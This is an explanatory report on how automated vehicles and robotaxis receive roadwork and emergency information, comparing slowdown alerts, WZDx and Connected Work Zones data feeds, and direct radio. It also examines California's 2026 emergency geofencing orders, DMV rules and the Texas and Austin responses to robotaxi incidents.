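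In the study, 43% of the trucks that received a dangerous slowdown alert never dropped below 45 mph in the next few minutes. Some of those alerts were probably false, and others concerned slowdowns that were mild or had cleared. About 8% of alerts of both kinds reached trucks already in slow traffic. A human driver can ignore a mistaken alert, but an automated truck that braked firmly for every alert would often brake unnecessarily.

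According to the Kodiak announcement, drivers who receive Safety Cloud alerts slow down by 17% on average, from 70 mph to 58. The announcement cites only unnamed "studies", so the figure is hard to assess. The Queensland trial, which had a control group, found speed reductions of only 1% to 3% at roadworks.

### Work zone data feeds

Road agencies have long recorded their closures, but each in its own format. In 2018, agencies and companies working with the US Department of Transportation produced a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx). According to U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*, the format is meant to help both human drivers and automated driving systems. The last version of the format, 4.2, came out in February 2023.

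The successor is a formal standard, AASHTO, ITE and NEMA's *Connected Work Zones Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00* (2024), written by associations of state highway officials, transport engineers and equipment makers. It keeps most of the WZDx structure. A feed is a file at a web address, with an entry for each closure. The main fields are:

| Field | Content | Use to an automated vehicle |
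|---|---|---|
| Geometry | A line along the affected road | Finding the closure on its map |
| Road name and direction | For example, Interstate 280 northbound | Ignoring closures on the other side |
| Start and end times | Planned times, with a way to mark them as verified | Knowing when to expect the closure |
| Vehicle impact | All lanes open, some closed or all closed | Deciding whether to take another route |
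| Lanes | The position and status of each lane | Choosing a lane early |
| Worker presence | Whether people are on site | Slowing down |
| Update time | When the entry last changed | Judging whether it is out of date |

Agencies often leave some fields in their work zone data feeds blank. A second kind of feed reports the position and status of equipment such as arrow boards, so a company can check whether a planned closure has begun.

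#### Who publishes them

The federal registry lists 25 publishers, 20 of which are state transport departments. Arizona's and California's departments are not listed, but Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and the San Francisco Bay Area's transport planning agency are.

California is absent even though it has plenty of data. In a survey for *Connected Work Zone Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00 Validation Report* (Insignares and Gonzales, 2026), Caltrans said that its Lane Closure System receives about 50,000 closure requests a month. If one request in a hundred contained an error, there would be about 17 faulty entries a day. Caltrans described its use of WZDx as research and said it had no plans to move to the new standard.

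#### How complete and timely they are

Caltrans says its data update one to two minutes after someone enters a change, but it can take much longer for anyone to enter it. In Colorado, contractors tell a traffic control centre about a closure, and staff there record it. Connected arrow boards and vehicle trackers improve some entries, but only a limited number of sites have them. The state's software has to use each device's location and the time to infer which work zone it belongs to.

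Fetching the data adds more delay. A company's computer has to keep requesting the feed, because the standard has no way to push changes out as they happen. If Caltrans takes two minutes to update its feed and the company checks once a minute, a car at 30 metres per second could travel 5.4 kilometres before the change reaches it. Colorado has asked for a push option and for a way to request only recent changes or data for a particular area.

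Insignares and Gonzales also tested two feeds in January 2026. An equipment feed from the manufacturer Ver-Mac passed. Colorado's feed met all the mandatory requirements but failed an optional one because of a blank email address. The tests checked the feeds' format but not whether the data matched the road, so a feed could pass even if it listed every closure in the wrong lane.

Live alerts also have gaps. Indiana's payment records show 3,957 days of queue-truck work up to July 2022, but the trucks left digital records for only 2,927, or 74%. Some trucks had no transponder or had it switched off, and the two sets of records don't cover exactly the same period and roads. Alerts may also reach only some apps. At the time, one of Indiana's two providers, iCone, which accounted for 45% of the recorded hours, sent alerts only to Waze, so a driver using Apple Maps would have missed them.

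### Comparison with direct radio

| | Direct radio | Live internet alert | Work zone feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About a tenth of a second | Probably seconds, or over 30 seconds with slow trackers | Minutes, plus the time before someone makes the entry |
| Where it works | Within a few hundred metres of a transmitter | Wherever the sender and the car have a mobile signal | On any road whose agency publishes closures |
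| Equipment in the car | A compatible radio | An ordinary mobile connection | None, if the company's computers plan the route |
| Cost to the sender | Just under €6,000 for each German trailer | A transponder and a service, or an existing tracker | Software and staff time |
| Trace of a wrong entry | The sender's digital signature | The alert service's records | The account of the person who entered it |

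Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the full delay between a fire engine turning on its lights and the alert appearing on a car's screen. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a parked engine if the alert reaches cars a kilometre away. It matters more for an ambulance travelling at 25 metres per second, which moves 50 metres between position reports if it sends one every two seconds.

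Sending alerts over the internet is cheaper to start than direct radio because most of the equipment is already in place. In 2021, the federal government gave about $2.4 million to 13 work zone data projects, or roughly $180,000 each. That would buy about 30 German trailer units, while a data feed can cover a whole state. Direct radio is still better where there is no phone signal or when a phone mast loses power.

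#### Who answers for a wrong entry?

Finding the source of an error is easier than deciding who is responsible for it. A contractor might enter the wrong lane on a closure request, Caltrans might approve the request, and a mapping company might pass the error on to a robotaxi operator. Everyone after the contractor could reasonably say they relied on the party before them. No public rule appears to settle how they would share the blame for a crash. The robotaxi operator would have a weak excuse, though, because its vehicle is supposed to recognise a closed lane without help.

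Contracts could encourage better data. Indiana paid about $5.7 million for its queue trucks, or roughly $1,440 per truck per day, whether or not an alert went out. Sakhare and colleagues suggest linking part of the payment to the digital records the state receives. A contractor who forgot to switch on the transponder would then be paid less.

### Would these warnings have prevented the known failures?

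The planned ramp closures that Waymo's robotaxis drove past in Phoenix are the strongest argument for using a feed. A wrong entry would only have sent passengers on a detour. But a company that relied on the federal registry might have missed these closures, because the registry does not list Arizona's transport department, which runs the state's freeways. The company would have needed the state's own closure notices.

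Feeds are less certain to help with cones along an open freeway. Some of the incursions that led to the ban reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) happened in that setting. A feed entry that gives only where a work zone starts and ends can make a car slow down over that stretch, but the car still has to work out which lane is closed. Crews may also start late, finish early or move the closure during the night.

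In June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire before responders had put out cones. No schedule could have listed the fire, but a transponder on the fire engine could have sent an alert as soon as the engine set off with its lights on, if the department had one and Zoox's software received the alert.

The unplanned traffic break on Interstate 280 is the hardest case for internet alerts. Data that took three minutes to reach a car could arrive after such a break had ended. Transponders on the patrol cars would have been fast enough, but an alert triggered by the lights alone would have been as vague as the equivalent radio message. The officers would have needed a separate button for "hold traffic behind me", and Waymo's software would have needed a rule to obey that message.

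## California's electronic orders to clear an area

Since 1 July 2026, California officials have been able to order robotaxis away from an emergency, even if the vehicles don't recognise it. An official sends the company an emergency geofencing message, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. (A geofence is a boundary on a digital map.) Unlike these orders, the alerts that fire engines send to individual cars only provide information.

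The power to issue these orders comes from Assembly Bill 1777, which California enacted in 2024. On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted regulations to carry it out. The law covers only vehicles operating with no human operator on board, so it does not apply to a Tesla whose driver is supervising Full Self-Driving.

### Who can send an order, and what it contains

The statute, as published by FindLaw, describes a message that "directs an autonomous vehicle to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency". Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can send one. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for vehicle testing counts firefighters and ambulance crews as first responders, and its definitions also apply to commercial service. An emergency is a "sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to protect people, property or essential public services.

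The message must include a location and an initial duration. The official can identify the location by a street address, a junction, coordinates or any other customary method. But an address is only a point, so someone also has to decide how far from it vehicles should stay. On a freeway, the official would need to add the direction of travel, because coordinates alone could be taken to cover both carriageways.

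The law allows any "commonly available communication methods", which presumably include email. That makes the system cheap to start, but it has no common digital format like the ones for radio warnings and work zone feeds. Each company has 30 business days to give an agency the information it needs to start sending orders, so an agency that asked on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August.

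The statute doesn't specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. A forged order could make robotaxis leave a neighbourhood, though it would be less dangerous than a forged command to brake. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for commercial service does require companies to meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands".

### What the company has to do

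These duties all began on 1 July 2026:

| Duty | Time limit | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency telephone line | 30 seconds | When the official calls |
| Connect an official who uses the vehicle's two-way voice device | 30 seconds | When the official makes the request |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes | When the company receives the message |
| Send the DMV a police notice of noncompliance | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority | When the company receives the notice |

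The statute requires the company to "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes, but the vehicles don't have to leave the area in that time. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* instead describes a duty to make a vehicle detour or exit within two minutes. A robotaxi travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that is several blocks away when the official sends the order could reach the scene before the company has to act.

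Vehicles outside the area need only a new route, so the order can work even if their cameras would not have recognised the fire engine. Leaving is harder for a vehicle already inside, because the same sensors and software that may have misread the scene must guide it past the hoses and firefighters.

The telephone line and the voice device are more useful for those vehicles. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle and be able to immobilise it, move it as the official directs or let the official move it.

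Thirty seconds would be much shorter than some earlier waits. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, citing Wired's reporting, describes a San Francisco incident in which someone waited 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency line. Officials also said that connections could take up to three minutes.

### Objections to the draft rules

The DMV's first draft, published in April 2025, would have kept an area closed to robotaxis until the agency that sent the order canceled it. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), objected in comments it prepared with the city's police and fire departments. It argued that canceling each order would take up dispatchers' and responders' time, and that the statute already let an order expire unless an official extended it.

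The DMV agreed, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it changed the text to match the statute. This is probably the better rule, but it creates the opposite risk. If a busy fire captain forgets to extend a one-hour order, robotaxis can return while hoses are still lying across the street.

Developers persuaded the DMV to narrow other parts of the draft. They objected to requiring a manual override because some robotaxis have no driving controls and because vehicle design is a matter for NHTSA. Some commenters also worried that people would misuse published instructions for the override. The final rules require a company to give police and firefighters access to an override only if the vehicle has one.

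The DMV also dropped a requirement for a status indicator that responders could read from outside the vehicle. It again cited federal authority and said the requirement could impede innovation.

San Francisco thought this was a mistake. In December 2025, SFMTA (2025) described a crash near a freeway on-ramp, where firefighters found as many as five or six automated vehicles stopped close to an overturned car with injured people inside. The crew could not quickly confirm that the vehicles would stay put, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients. If they had called about six vehicles one at a time and each call had taken the full 30 seconds to connect, they would have spent three minutes waiting for answers.

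A California law from October 2025 allows turquoise lamps that show when the automated driving system is on, but a firefighter cannot tell from the lamp alone whether the vehicle is about to move.

The city also asked for monthly evidence that companies meet the 30-second standard, showing how many calls connected within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and how many took longer. Under the final rules for commercial service, companies certify their own compliance and do not have to report those figures. The DMV can still request information about a particular incident, but that is a poor substitute for routine data because someone first has to notice the problem and report it.

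After commenters objected, the DMV also dropped a draft requirement that automated vehicles identify every type of emergency vehicle used by every agency. The vehicles must instead detect active emergency vehicles and respond as traffic law requires. That seems sensible, since a robotaxi can stay out of a fire engine's way without identifying the department that owns it.

### Notices, permits and later penalties

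A police officer who sees a driverless vehicle apparently break a traffic law can issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV. A human driver would face a fine and points on their licence, but according to FOX 11 Los Angeles, the law sets no specific penalty for a company that collects repeated notices. The DMV decides how the notices affect the company's permit.

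San Francisco worried that officers would find the notices too much trouble to issue. In its December comments, the city complained that the form relied on a written narrative, while the ordinary traffic ticket has boxes to tick. An officer might have to go back to the station to complete the form. If so, a low number of notices could be due as much to the paperwork as to good driving by the vehicles.

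A late response to a geofencing order would be particularly hard for an officer to prove. The officer can see a robotaxi inside the closed area but can't tell when the company received the message or directed its fleet, so the DMV would need the company's records.

The permit is the stronger means of enforcement. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, operating hours or service area, bar it from certain types of road, or require a person in each vehicle. It can also suspend or revoke the permit if the company breaks any of the deployment rules, normally after 30 days' notice. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did before barring Waymo from freeways in November. The company can request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

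*New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) quotes a DMV statement that vehicles which violate a geofencing restriction "may be subject to permit restrictions or suspension". These measures suit a company that repeatedly ignores orders better than a single robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes. For a single incident like that, a fleet-wide restriction would probably be disproportionate, and a notice carries no automatic fine.

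In July, a San Francisco supervisor called for penalties on companies whose vehicles interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed Senate Bill 1246, which establishes local penalties when a robotaxi blocks responders for more than 30 minutes. The law also requires companies to provide local technicians who can help at the scene, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. San Francisco had reported waiting as long as 90 minutes for company staff. The law takes effect on 1 July 2028.

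### Texas plans and Austin's emails

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, with new regulations that will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June. A plan can settle in advance who monitors the company's inbox overnight, but that person would learn which streets to clear from an order.

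Austin was already sending such messages, as requests rather than orders. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* explains that when officials expect many responders at an incident, they email the companies and ask them to keep vehicles out of a 1,000-foot (about 300-metre) radius for at least an hour. That area can cover several city blocks. California's law does not specify a distance.

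The city has very little authority over the companies because the state regulates them. After a Waymo blocked an ambulance at the March 2026 shooting, Waymo said it had updated its geofencing for major incidents to match or exceed the city's request, which suggests that its earlier practice fell short. The city still recommended that all companies geofence serious emergencies, and it asked the state to let the Texas DMV restrict a fleet immediately after a serious crash.

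Vehicles still need to read signals even with geofencing. Matt Holmes, an Austin fire battalion chief, said his department had offered to set up hose lines and practise hand signals with Waymo's vehicles, but that the company had not yet accepted.

### A fire, a shooting and a traffic break

An order is most useful when the emergency lasts much longer than it takes to send one. If an official sends the order s minutes after the emergency begins and the company takes the full two minutes, the order is in force for a share of the emergency equal to

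1 − (s + 2) / T

where T is the emergency's total length in minutes. For a fire that lasts an hour, an order sent after five minutes covers 88% of it. For a five-minute traffic break, an order sent after one minute covers 40%, and for a three-minute break it covers none.

A dispatcher can improve on this by issuing the order when sending the fire engine. If the engine takes five minutes to arrive, the company will have directed its vehicles away at least three minutes before the crew starts work. An early order might have kept the Zoox robotaxi out of the smoke in June 2026, but companies' duty to follow these orders began eleven days later.

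The Austin shooting would have been a harder case for these orders. Crews reached the scene within 57 seconds, less than half the time California gives a company to act. The Waymo that blocked the ambulance was about a block and a half from the bar, so an order covering a 1,000-foot circle around the bar would have included it. A second Waymo had stopped because of the people on foot around it, and an order to leave would not have cleared its path.

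The traffic break on Interstate 280 fits the rule even less well, because the patrol cars keep moving. At 20 mph they would travel about a kilometre in two minutes, so the order would have to cover the whole stretch of freeway ahead of them. A robotaxi already behind the patrol cars should also keep its place in the queue, but an order to leave the area could lead it to try to pass them.

A telephone call would have been more suitable, because the person who answers must be able to stop the vehicle. But an officer weaving across a freeway can't easily make that call, so a dispatcher would have to make it and identify the robotaxi causing the trouble.

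The Highway Patrol's account does not make clear whether this was possible. According to Potter, the agency had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. By then, the legal requirement that Waymo answer such calls within 30 seconds had been in effect for four months. Neither Potter nor Police1 reports whether anyone tried to call, or whether the Highway Patrol had arranged to send Waymo geofencing orders. Potter does not mention a citation.

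The rule probably does not cover planned closures, because scheduled roadworks are not a "sudden, unexpected occurrence". For these, the DMV requires companies to keep their maps up to date and to consider reliable public information "when appropriate", which is a much looser duty. The definition probably also excludes most motorcades. San Francisco's police say they have had to park one motorcycle officer in front of each automated vehicle to keep it off a motorcade route.

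### What the public can learn about the orders

The rules for commercial service do not require companies to report how many geofencing orders they receive, how quickly they act on them or whether their vehicles stay away. This information would have to come from a company, an emergency agency or a DMV inquiry. A useful record would include when the official sent each order, when the company directed its fleet and when the last vehicle left the area.

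Companies must file quarterly reports on vehicles that become immobilised, which should provide some related data. The DMV's December 2025 draft required companies to say whether each vehicle was blocking an emergency vehicle or interfering with an emergency scene. San Francisco doubted that companies were good judges of this. In one incident, automated vehicles came too close to an emergency scene, and their operator said they could not move because responders or their equipment were too close to them.

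Zoox introduced its version of the voice device before the deadline, and San Francisco officials had used it by December 2025 but did not publish connection times. Senate Bill 1246 will require companies to report how quickly they respond to incidents involving their vehicles, but only from July 2028, two years after the 30-second duty began.
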